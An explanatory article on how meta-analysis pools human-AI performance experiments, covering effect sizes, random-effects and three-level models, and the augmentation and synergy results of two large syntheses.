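# Meta-analysis of human-AI studies: pooling experiments that differ in task, AI accuracy and outcome

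## What a meta-analysis does with experiments on people working with AI

Meta-analysis statistically combines the results of two or more separate studies of one question. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) traces an early case to 1904, when Karl Pearson combined correlations from several studies of a typhoid vaccine; Gene Glass coined the name in 1976. Researchers have used the method for decades in medicine, psychology and economics, and now also apply it to experiments that measure how well people do a task with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. There are hundreds of these experiments, and their results conflict.

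Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone wrote the two largest syntheses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them on AI systems that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled 451 experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images, and used AI agents for most of the reviewing.

### One experiment, three arms

Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong published a fairly typical experiment in 2023, in which the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone got 55% of the reviews right, and an AI model working alone got 73%. In the combined condition, people saw each review with the model's prediction, and in some cases a note on how accurate the model was for reviews of that type. They got 69% right.

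Each condition of an experiment is called an arm, and this experiment has all three that matter here: person alone, AI alone, and person with AI. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but people with AI were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The first result is a reason to give people the AI, but someone who also knew the second might ask why a person should be involved at all.

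An AI-alone arm needs no extra participants, since researchers only have to run the model on the same items and score the output, but most experiments leave it out. In AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found this arm in 54 of 451 experiments (12%), and those experiments supplied 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (9%). They had already criticized the omission in 2024, noting that studies of generative AI tended to compare people with and without the tool, although the tool alone might well have beaten the crowdworkers (people hired online for small paid tasks) who took part. The experiments that include the arm may also differ from the rest in other ways, so a result from the 54 may not hold for the other 397.

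### From eligibility rules to effect sizes

The statistics come late in a meta-analysis. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the medical-evidence network Cochrane's handbook for its reviewers, opens with the heading "Do not start here!" A pooled figure can mislead badly if the reviewers chose the studies carelessly.

Reviewers begin with eligibility rules, which determine what the average measures. For the 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only original, peer-reviewed experiments in English, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported all three arms. Each paper also had to give the number of participants and the standard deviation for each condition, or enough information to calculate them. The three-arm requirement excluded every two-arm study and any task that a person or an AI system cannot do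 alone. For AutoAnalysis, the same researchers no longer required an AI-alone arm but accepted only generative AI, excluding simple predictive models and "Wizard of Oz" set-ups, in which a hidden person or script plays the part of the AI. As a result, the two syntheses have hardly any studies in common, though they use the same statistical model.

The next step is to search for studies. For the 2024 synthesis, the team searched abstracts in three databases in July 2023 for words from four groups (a human, an AI system, collaboration, an experiment), and followed citations backwards and forwards from every paper that qualified. AutoAnalysis started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, and expanded to 15,495 by following citation links.

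Screening removes most of the papers a search finds. The July 2023 search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 were kept. In AutoAnalysis, one agent read 15,495 titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers, then a second agent read the full papers and kept 420. To check the agents, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different family repeat the decisions on a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. This is somewhat reassuring, though 30 papers is a small sample and two models can make the same mistake.

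Extraction means recording the mean score, standard deviation and number of participants for each arm. Papers often don't report all of these directly. The 2024 synthesis team calculated missing values from confidence intervals or standard errors, recomputed figures from raw data, wrote to authors, and as a last resort read values off published plots with a digitising tool. Small mistakes at this stage can cause large errors. Deeks and colleagues mention reviewers entering a standard error in place of the standard deviation. With 100 people in an arm, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a standardized effect would come out ten times too large.

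The reviewers use these numbers to compute an effect size for each comparison, which expresses the difference between two arms on a scale meant to be comparable across studies. Both syntheses use Hedges' g, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Where a lower score is better, as with errors or completion time, the reviewers flip the sign so that a positive g always means the person with AI did better.

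### Pooling three invented studies

The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the effect sizes, and choosing the weights requires an assumption about the true effects. Consider an example with invented numbers, in which three studies compared people working with AI to people working alone. Study A has 400 participants and an effect size of g = 0.20, Study B has 100 and g = 0.60, and Study C has 40 and g = 1.00. Their sampling variances, which measure how much each result could vary by chance, are about 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10.

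A fixed-effect model assumes that all three studies estimate one common true effect and differ only by chance. The best weight for each study is then the inverse of its variance:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i}, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}$$

The weights are 100, 25 and 10, which sum to 135. The pooled estimate is (100 × 0.20 + 25 × 0.60 + 10 × 1.00) / 135 = 0.33. Its standard error is the square root of 1/135, or 0.086, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.50.

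A random-effects model assumes that the true effect itself differs from study to study. The target is now the mean of those true effects, and the reviewer must also estimate how much they vary. Haghnejad and Farahati give the most widely used procedure, which Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird proposed in 1986. It starts from Q, the weighted sum of squared distances between the results and the fixed-effect average. Here Q is 8.0. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would come out near the number of studies minus one, which is 2. The procedure turns the excess into a between-study variance, tau squared:

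$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i} = \frac{8-2}{135-79.4} = 0.108$$

The reviewer adds this amount to each study's variance before inverting it. This raises study A's variance from 0.01 to 0.118 and study C's from 0.10 to 0.208.

| Study | Effect (g) | Variance | Fixed-effect weight | Share | Random-effects weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (400 people) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 100 | 74% | 8.5 | 42% |
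| B (100 people) | 0.60 | 0.04 | 25 | 19% | 6.8 | 34% |
| C (40 people) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 | 7% | 4.8 | 24% |
| Pooled estimate | | | 0.33 | | 0.53 | |

Adding the same amount to a small variance and a larger one brings their ratio closer to one, so the studies' weights become more equal. Study A had ten times the weight of study C and now has less than twice as much. If there is a single true effect, 400 people give a much more precise estimate of it than 40 do. If true effects vary, the 400 people give a precise estimate of the effect in study A, which is still only one case among many. In their 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated a variance of 1.19 in true effects when comparing human-AI combinations with the better of person and AI alone. With that value in the example, study A would get less than 10% more weight than study C.

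The two averages, 0.33 and 0.53, estimate different quantities. *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (2010) explains that people treat the models as interchangeable because their formulas are similar, although their assumptions are fundamentally different. Human-AI experiments are unlikely to share a single common effect, and both large syntheses use random effects. But in the example the small studies report the large effects, so the random-effects average moves towards them. If publication bias produced that pattern, the model makes the distortion worse.

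Three studies are also too few to draw firm conclusions from. The usual formula gives a random-effects interval of 0.09 to 0.96. An adjustment by Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp, which allows for the uncertainty in tau squared, widens it to −0.44 to 1.49. Deeks and colleagues regard neither interval as satisfactory with so few studies, because the first is probably too narrow and the second may be too wide. Both large syntheses apply the adjustment, which changes the interval much less with dozens or hundreds of experiments.

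After pooling, reviewers usually look for moderators, study features that go with larger or smaller effects. They use meta-regression, in which each data point is an effect size and the predictors are features such as the type of task. Deeks and colleagues advise against it with fewer than ten studies. They also stress that such comparisons are observational even when every study was a randomised experiment, because nobody assigned the features to the studies at random. If study C had used doctors and study A crowdworkers, expertise might explain the difference in their effects, but so might any other difference between the studies.

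### Several effect sizes from one experiment

The example gave each study one result, but real experiments usually have several. The 2024 synthesis has 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, or about 3.5 per experiment, and AutoAnalysis has more than four per experiment.

An experiment might compare people working alone with people using one of three versions of an AI assistant, one that shows only a prediction, one that adds a confidence score, and one that adds an explanation. Measuring both accuracy and speed gives six effect sizes. If the people working alone happen to be weak participants, the assistant looks better in all six comparisons. *A Guide to Conducting a Meta-Analysis with Non-Independent Effect Sizes* (Cheung, 2019) lists shared control groups and multiple outcomes among the common sources of dependence between effect sizes. Another is that results from one study tend to resemble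 each other even when they come from separate groups of people.

Treating such results as independent makes the pooled estimate look more certain than it is. In an extreme and again invented case, the six effect sizes each have a variance of 0.04 and are perfect copies of one another. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.08, but the correct figure is 0.20 because five of the six results add no information.

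Both syntheses answer with a three-level model. In Cheung's notation, effect size *i* from experiment *j* is

$$y_{ij} = \beta + u_{(2)ij} + u_{(3)j} + e_{ij}$$

where β is the overall mean and *e* is sampling error. The term *u*₍₃₎ is the amount by which the whole experiment departs from the mean, and *u*₍₂₎ is the further departure of one result within it. All results from an experiment share the same *u*₍₃₎, so collecting more of them cannot average it away. An experiment with twenty effect sizes therefore cannot outvote twenty experiments with one each.

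The model still assumes that sampling errors within an experiment are independent, and a shared person-alone arm violates that assumption. Both syntheses therefore add robust variance estimation, which recalculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the results. For each experiment, it adds up the weighted differences between the effect sizes and the pooled estimate. Differences in the same direction accumulate instead of cancelling, which increases the standard error. According to *robumeta* (2015), a paper on software for the method, this gives valid standard errors without an exact model of how the results depend on each other.

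Meta-analysts must also decide what counts as an independent unit. Vaccaro and colleagues treated experiments with different participants as independent even when they came from the same paper. When they grouped by paper instead, their two main pooled estimates each changed by only 0.01.

### How the experiments differ

The formulas will accept any set of effect sizes, however unlike the experiments behind them. Human-AI studies differ in at least these respects:

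- Task: 336 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 synthesis come from tasks where people chose among options or gave a number, and only 34 from open-ended creation, so the average mostly describes decisions.
- AI accuracy: people who follow the advice of a good model gain and people who follow a poor one lose, so identical behaviour can produce opposite effects.
- Interface: most experiments show the person a prediction and leave the decision to them, whereas Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2023) had the model classify the images it expected to judge better and pass on the rest, so one average covers very different ways of working together.
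- Participants: doctors, students and crowdworkers start from different levels of skill, which changes how much room there is for help.
- Outcome measure: a common scale lets reviewers average accuracy, speed and rated quality, but it cannot make a faster answer worth as much as a more accurate one.
- Number of items: some studies score people on 500 images and others on 15, and the weights in the 2024 synthesis reflect variation between participants only, so they take no separate account of how noisy a 15-image score is.

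The standard criticism of pooling such different experiments is that it mixes apples and oranges. Deeks and colleagues reply that the mixture is fine if the question is about fruit, as when reviewers average trials of different drugs from one class. That reasoning applies to asking whether AI assistance helps people, on average, in the experiments researchers have chosen to run, but not to asking whether one particular tool will help a hospital's radiologists. They also caution that an average may mislead when results vary considerably, especially when they point in opposite directions, and say that a review can do without one.

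## The two largest syntheses of human-AI performance and their results

Each synthesis has two main results. Human augmentation is the difference in performance between people with AI and people alone. Human-AI synergy is the difference between people with AI and whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In the fake-review experiment, people scored 14 points higher with the AI's help than alone, which is augmentation, and 4 points lower than the AI alone, which is negative synergy. Both syntheses find that, on average, people do better with AI than without it, but not as well as the better of the two alone.

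### The 2024 synthesis

The version of the 2024 synthesis that reviewers read in spring 2023 covered 25 papers from a single year and measured synergy as a ratio of mean scores, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. It also included new experiments in which people wrote web-page code with GPT-3, an early language model. The reviewers wanted a broader review, and one suggested cutting an experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues removed the new experiments, switched to Hedges' g and extended the review to three and a half years of papers, for a total of 74.

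The pooled estimate for augmentation was g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores in both arms follow a bell curve with the same spread, this effect puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people working alone (the paper does not make this conversion). The estimate for synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), which is small by the usual conventions but clearly below zero. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that, on the performance measures studied, using either a person alone or an AI alone would have been better than using the combinations that researchers tested. Thomas Malone called this "our most surprising finding" in *When humans and AI work best together*, an article from MIT Sloan, his own business school.

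Negative synergy means that the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI, not necessarily worse than both. This is easy to misread because in both papers Vaccaro and colleagues sometimes write that combinations did worse than "either" humans or AI alone. The supplement to the 2024 paper has two further comparisons. People with AI beat the weaker of person and AI by 1.14 (0.90 to 1.38). They also scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. The average combination therefore performed between the two, nearer to the better one.

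The MIT Sloan article also blurs this by describing the combination as no better than the AI alone. The −0.23 is the gap between the combination and whichever of the person or the AI was better, and the person was better in 121 of the 370 comparisons. To gain the advantage this figure implies, an organisation would have to know in advance whether its staff or its AI system was better at the task. Although the overall average is negative, the combination beat both the person and the AI in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks.

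One of the journal's reviewers objected to judging human-AI combinations by average performance. The reviewer argued that people stay involved in fields such as bail decisions and radiology because of concern about rare and serious errors, which an average score does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this mattered, and they write in the final paper that it may still make sense to include people who can catch such errors, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. A hospital therefore can't use the average effect of −0.23 on its own to decide whether it needs a radiologist to check the scans.

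### How far the 2024 estimates depend on the analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways to check whether a few studies or one choice of method produced the result. Besides grouping effect sizes by paper, they removed 11 outliers for synergy and 9 for augmentation. They counted an effect size as an outlier if it was more than three standard deviations out or had an unusually large influence on the average. They also left out a single effect size, experiment or paper at a time, and dropped the effect sizes they had estimated from plots or incomplete figures.

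| Analysis of the 2024 data | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Grouped by paper | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.04) |
| Without outliers | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.69) | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.11) |
| Leaving out one item at a time | between 0.61 and 0.66 | between −0.28 and −0.19 |
| Without estimated values | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.75) | −0.21 (−0.36 to −0.05) |

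None of these changes moves either estimate by more than 0.05, and synergy is always significantly negative. The result doesn't depend on any single paper. But all the checks use the same kind of model on nearly the same data, so they are a fairly weak test.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a separate team, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), reanalysed the same 370 effect sizes with a Bayesian method that averages over many models, some of which allow for publication bias. They split the data by whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback (272 effect sizes), synergy was −0.17, with a 95% credible interval from −0.37 to 0.00. With feedback (98 effect sizes), it was 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). Neither figure is credibly different from zero. For the no-feedback group, the evidence favoured a real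 effect over no effect by a factor of only 1.4, which is close to no evidence either way.

This makes the negative sign seem less certain than the table suggests. It doesn't overturn the 2024 result, because splitting the data leaves fewer effect sizes in each group, which widens the intervals, and the estimate for the larger group is still negative. Berger and colleagues focus more on what the experiments left out. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition with feedback, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. They argue that the negative average reflects people who had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. That is plausible but still a hypothesis, because none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant.

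### AutoAnalysis

In the AutoAnalysis data release of 26 October 2026, augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but this estimate uses only the 54 experiments with an AI-alone arm. Both figures will change as the system adds papers. AutoAnalysis has more than five times as many effect sizes as the 2024 synthesis overall, but less than half as many for synergy.

Most other syntheses in this area are far smaller. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 21 results from 2,798 participants on how creative people's ideas were with and without generative AI. Their estimate was also positive, at 0.273, but its interval, from 0.018 to 0.528, almost reaches zero and is about three times as wide as the one for augmentation in AutoAnalysis. The estimate is not fully independent evidence, because Vaccaro and colleagues used the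 studies in this review as one starting point for their own search.

The AutoAnalysis estimate for synergy is more sensitive to outliers than the 2024 estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged an experiment as an outlier if its results differed significantly from the prediction of a model fitted to all the other experiments. Removing 8 outliers from the 54 experiments with an AI-alone arm changed the synergy estimate from −0.35 to −0.20 (p = 0.004). Removing 49 of 451 experiments lowered the augmentation estimate from 0.53 to 0.45. No single experiment had enough influence to trigger a warning, but the eight synergy outliers together account for more than 40% of the estimated loss.

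The estimate of −0.20 may not be the better one, because the model assumes that true effects vary between experiments, so an extreme result may be a correct measurement of an unusual case. The rule also removed about 15% of the experiments in the synergy analysis, whereas the 2024 rule removed about 3% of the effect sizes. It is safer to conclude that average synergy in these experiments was negative and that its size depends heavily on a few of them.

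They also fitted four other models to every comparison, including a fixed-effect model and an unweighted average, and published the results on the project's website.

### What the two sets of results have in common

| | 2024 synthesis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Any, including simple models and Wizard-of-Oz set-ups | Generative AI only |
| Arms required | Person alone, AI alone, person with AI | Person alone, person with AI |
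| Publications | Peer-reviewed, in English | Peer-reviewed, in English |
| Publication dates | January 2020 to June 2023 | No fixed window; data release of 26 October 2026 |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 (54 with AI alone) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
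| Augmentation without outliers | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Synergy without outliers | −0.25 | −0.20 |

Both syntheses found negative synergy, and this agreement is informative mainly because they share almost no studies. A few badly run experiments in the first set can't explain the result in the second. The negative synergy in the 2024 synthesis also can't be just a quirk of older AI systems that output a label or a number, since it appears again with systems that write and hold a conversation.

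In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues recommended looking for synergy in creative work with generative AI. They thought it especially promising, partly because the few creation tasks in their data had a positive average. Michelle Vaccaro said in the MIT Sloan article that generative AI was better suited to collaboration than earlier systems because people could draft, edit and rework material with it in a cycle. Two years later the average for generative AI was still negative, a result that is more persuasive because it went against what the researchers had hoped to find.

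The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because the same three people designed both and used the same effect size, statistical model and definition of synergy. A flaw in any of these would affect both results in the same way. The positive effect for augmentation is also less surprising because researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. The reviewer who raised the problem of rare errors made this point in 2023, and predicted that as AI improved, combinations would rarely beat the better of the human or the AI alone on average.

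### Why the sizes are not directly comparable

The differences in the table are too uncertain to show that generative AI helps people less than older AI did or falls further short of synergy. Neither paper reports these differences, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) for augmentation and −0.12 (−0.35 to 0.11) for synergy. Both intervals include zero. Removing outliers reverses the order for synergy, with estimates of −0.25 in the 2024 data and −0.20 in AutoAnalysis.

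Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the eligibility rules changed along with the technology. Of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 synthesis, 198 came from deep learning models, 107 from what the researchers called shallow models (simpler kinds of machine learning), and 65 from Wizard-of-Oz set-ups. AutoAnalysis excludes the last two groups, so at least 172 of the effect sizes, or 46%, would fail its rules (again calculated from the published counts). Many of the deep learning models would fail too, because they classified images or text rather than generating anything. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the 2024 effect sizes describe that older literature and may not describe how people work with current systems.

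The rule on the AI-alone arm matters just as much. In the 2024 synthesis, both estimates use the same 370 comparisons, so the drop from 0.64 to −0.23 results from changing the baseline. In AutoAnalysis, the drop from 0.53 to −0.35 reflects a change in both the baseline and the set of experiments, because the second estimate uses only the 54 three-arm experiments. These may differ from the other experiments, for instance if researchers who test the AI alone choose tasks on which they already expect it to do well.

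The same problem affects the comparison of 0.64 with 0.53. Every experiment behind the 2024 figure of 0.64 had an AI-alone arm, but most of those behind the AutoAnalysis figure of 0.53 lacked one and could not have qualified for the 2024 synthesis. A closer comparison for 0.64 would be the augmentation effect in only the 54 three-arm experiments.

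## The comparison baseline: better than the person, or better than both

Many experiments judge an AI assistant by whether people do better with it than without it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argued that an assistant can pass this test and still be the wrong choice, because the AI might do better alone. They concluded that this was the case in all eight earlier studies they examined of AI systems that explain their predictions. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people classified 51% correctly alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone classified 87% correctly. In another, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000.

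Bansal and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, complementary performance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. They reasoned that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it added something to the decision. They tested whether teams could meet the standard in experiments where the person and the AI were about equally accurate. In one, crowdworkers sorted beer reviews into positive and negative, and the researchers selected reviews so that the AI was right 84% of the time. People alone scored 82%, and people who saw the AI's prediction and its confidence scored 89%. An extra bonus started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI. The combination also beat both partners in the other two tasks, so the standard is attainable, at least when neither partner is much more accurate than the other.

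Vaccaro and colleagues call the same standard "synergy". In a draft they called it "strong synergy", a term from research on groups of people, and used "weak synergy" for combinations that beat only one of the two partners. In the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, a reviewer objected that a strong AI improving a weak person's performance is no different from what Google or Word does, and that synergy should benefit both sides. The researchers then adopted "augmentation" for a gain over the person alone.

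### Four outcomes and three experiments

The supplement to the 2024 synthesis defines four outcomes. H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table applies the definitions to three experiments from the 2024 data. One used hotel reviews and another used bird images, both with scores in percent. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries of online posts, and raters scored the edited summaries out of 7.

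| Outcome | Definition | Hotel reviews (H 55, AI 73, HAI 69) | Bird images (H 81, AI 73, HAI 90) | Summaries (H 5.8, AI 4.7, HAI 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human augmentation | HAI > H | Yes, by 14 | Yes, by 9 | No, 0.3 short |
| AI augmentation | HAI > AI | No, 4 short | Yes, by 17 | Yes, by 0.8 |
| Human-AI synergy | HAI > max(H, AI) | No, 4 short | Yes, by 9 | No, 0.3 short |
| Negative synergy | HAI < min(H, AI) | No | No | No |

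Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran the hotel and bird experiments with a mock AI whose accuracy they fixed in advance. Each participant labelled 30 items, and the AI was right on 22 of them (73%): 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks, but people were much better at labelling birds than at spotting fake hotel reviews, and only the bird experiment produced synergy.

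The bird result is less certain than it looks in the table. Each condition had about 25 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain over people alone runs from 0 to 16 points. Synergy also appeared only when the AI's predictions came with notes on which kinds of bird it often got wrong.

The term "negative synergy" is confusing because researchers use it in two ways. In the 2024 supplement, it means that the combination did worse than both partners, which happened in none of the three experiments above. But in AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also use it for combinations that did worse than only the better partner.

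### How a combination can beat each partner on average and still show no synergy

In the 2024 data, the average combination beat people alone and, less certainly, the AI alone, but not the better of the two. These results look contradictory, but two invented experiments show how they fit together:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
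| Experiment 2 | 80 | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 75 | 80 |

The combination scores 5 points above both the people's average and the AI's average, but 5 points below the better partner in each experiment. The baseline of 80 is higher than either partner's average because it uses the AI's score in the first experiment and the person's in the second. Someone could reach 80 only by choosing the better partner in each experiment.

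### Noise raises the baseline

The baseline can also be too high because of chance. For each comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues used whichever partner had the higher average in the experiment's own data. Every measured average is partly luck, so choosing the higher one favours the partner that was lucky.

Suppose that people and the AI both have a true accuracy of 70%, and that each measured average has a standard error of 3 points. One experiment might find 72% for people and 67% for the AI, and the next 68% and 73%. The baseline would be 72% and then 73%, although neither partner is really better than 70%. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected value of the higher average is

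$$E[\max] = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} = 70 + \frac{3}{1.77} \approx 71.7$$

where μ is the shared true accuracy and σ the standard error. A combination that was also exactly 70% accurate would therefore show a loss of 1.7 points on average. (This and the other calculations in this part are illustrations, not published results.)

The inflation shrinks quickly as the true difference between the partners grows, because chance then rarely changes which one scores higher. It falls to about a quarter of a point when the true difference is 5 points, and almost disappears at 10 points. It is also smaller when the AI's accuracy is fixed, as in the bird experiment, and only the people's average is uncertain. In that case it would be 1.2 points for equal partners.

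When the partners are equally good and each arm has *n* people's worth of data with the same spread of scores, the inflation is about 0.56/√*n* in units of Hedges' g. That is 0.11 with 25 people per arm and 0.06 with 100. The inflation is probably a small part of the 2024 synergy estimate of −0.23, because the partners in those data were usually not equal. The combination scored 0.23 below the better partner and 1.14 above the weaker one, so the partners were roughly 1.4 apart on average. Chance alone would put equal partners only about 0.2 apart with 25 people per arm. If every experiment did have an inflation of 0.11, it would explain about half of the estimate, and it can still matter in a single experiment with closely matched partners. Researchers can avoid it by using one set of data to decide which partner is better and another to measure the difference.

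### Does a negative average mean that people and AI should work separately?

The negative average suggests a simple argument: combinations do worse than the better of person and AI, so organisations should use one or the other alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reject that conclusion. They write that combining people and AI is not a bad idea, and that researchers should look for better ways of doing it. The argument does work in some cases. A website that wants accurate labels for hotel reviews, and can live with some mistakes, would do better with the AI alone than with the combination in the experiment. To apply more widely, the argument needs four assumptions:

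- The average holds for the organisation's own task and way of working.
- The organisation knows whether its staff or its AI system is better.
- The measured score covers everything that matters.
- The organisation is free to use either one alone.

The bird experiment shows that the average does not hold everywhere. An organisation that followed the average and assigned the task to people alone would have lost 9 points of accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues caution in AutoAnalysis that results vary too much to infer a lot about any particular application from the pooled estimates.

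The average also mostly reflects systems in which the AI gives input and a person makes the final decision, which make up more than 95% of those in the 2024 data. The system by Hemmer and colleagues, in which the model selects which images to leave to people, reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Only three experiments divided the work in advance like this, and their average synergy of 0.22 has an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too little evidence for a general recommendation. Still, an organisation whose combination performs badly can try redesigning it before giving it up.

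Knowing which partner is better matters because, on the 2024 averages, an organisation gains 0.23 over the combination if it picks the better partner but loses 1.14 if it picks the weaker one. It would have to pick correctly about 83% of the time to break even (1.14 divided by 1.37, a rough calculation that no paper reports). Always choosing the AI would have been right in 249 of the 370 comparisons, or 67%. The true threshold is probably lower than 83%, since people are most likely to pick wrongly when the two partners perform similarly, and the loss is then smaller.

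An organisation can often find out easily whether its staff or the AI is more accurate, by running the AI on past cases with known answers and comparing the result with the staff's record. But the answer may change. In a pilot study for the beer-review experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that people alone were 87% accurate, better than the 84% they then set for the AI. In the main experiment, people scored 82%, below the AI. The researchers had chosen new reviews and recruited new workers in between, and either change could have reversed the order. The same could happen in a company when its cases or staff change.

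Average accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. The journal reviewer who raised the problem of rare, serious errors pointed out that even an error rate of 1% or 0.1% can cripple a software system. In an invented example, an AI reads 10,000 scans and makes 500 errors, 20 of them severe. A radiologist working with the AI makes 600 errors on the same scans, but only 5 are severe. If a severe error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the AI alone does 2,480 units of harm and the combination does 1,095, even though the combination is one percentage point less accurate.

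The researchers replied in the Nature Human Behaviour file that the objection no longer applied directly, because they had dropped the ratio measure it was aimed at. But they also made the comparison with people alone a separate outcome, suitable for high-stakes settings, and recommended composite scores that include the expected cost of different errors. Neither change fully resolves the objection, because Hedges' g still compares average scores, as the ratio did. Where the experiments measured plain accuracy, the estimate of −0.23 therefore gives a severe error no more weight than a trivial one.

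The case for a human check also depends on people catching the AI's errors, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the bird experiment, the AI was only 20% accurate at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart. Cabrera and colleagues found that people who saw its predictions did worse on these birds than people with no AI. Warning notes removed the problem. In the hotel experiment, the notes did not help with the reviews they covered, although people could have got 80% of one group right by always reversing the AI's answer, since each review was either real or fake. The AI was wrong on 8 of 30 items in these experiments. People may be worse at catching an error that occurs once in a thousand cases, because they have had less reason to stay alert.

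Finally, an organisation may not be free to use the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues note that law or ethics can rule out full automation, and describe systems that advise judges on bail or doctors on hospital care while a person stays accountable for the decision. Another of the journal's reviewers argued that some work may always need people, however well AI performs, and Vaccaro and colleagues added a sentence saying that human augmentation is a useful measure in such cases. A court that must have a judge decide should ask whether judges do better with the AI than without it. The AI-alone result is still useful because it shows how much accuracy, if any, the court loses by having a judge decide.

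A rule that a person must decide doesn't guarantee that the person exercises independent judgement. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The researchers worried that in medicine, explanations might reassure doctors into agreeing with the AI. A hospital could then formally comply with the rule while its doctors approved whatever the AI recommended.

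## Standardized effect sizes and how study design changes them

The choice of baseline determines which two averages reviewers compare. They calculate Hedges' g by dividing the difference between those averages by a standard deviation. That standard deviation depends heavily on how the researchers ran the experiment, so an AI system can help people equally in two experiments and still produce very different effect sizes.

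### The formula

Suppose two separate groups have means *M*₁ and *M*₂, standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ people. The usual formulas are

$$s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}, \qquad g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2-2)-1}\right)\frac{M_1-M_2}{s_p}$$

The first formula pools the two standard deviations. The bracket in the second corrects for the fact that small samples overstate standardized effects on average. It lowers the result by about 4% with ten people per arm and by less than 1% with fifty. The sampling variance of g is approximately

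$$v = \frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2} + \frac{g^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}$$

With fifty people per arm and g = 0.5, the variance is 0.041 and the standard error is 0.20. The second term in the variance formula makes the standard error grow with g, which complicates tests for publication bias.

Vaccaro and colleagues chose g because it has no unit, so they could pool percentages, ratings and completion times in one model. But g measures a gain relative to how much people's scores vary, so anything that changes the variation also changes g, even if the AI is no more or less useful.

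### More test items give a larger effect

Suppose an AI system raises people's accuracy by 5 points, from about 70%. People's true accuracy also differs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If researchers could measure everyone's accuracy perfectly, the effect size would be 5/5 = 1.0. (The calculations in this part are worked examples, not published results, except where a source is named.)

Each person judges a limited number of items, so their score depends partly on luck. For someone with accuracy *p* who judges *M* items, luck adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. With an accuracy of 0.7 and 15 items, this is 0.7 × 0.3 / 15 = 0.014, a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across people, their scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 11.8²) = 12.8 points. A mean difference of 5 points then gives a g of 5/12.8 = 0.39.

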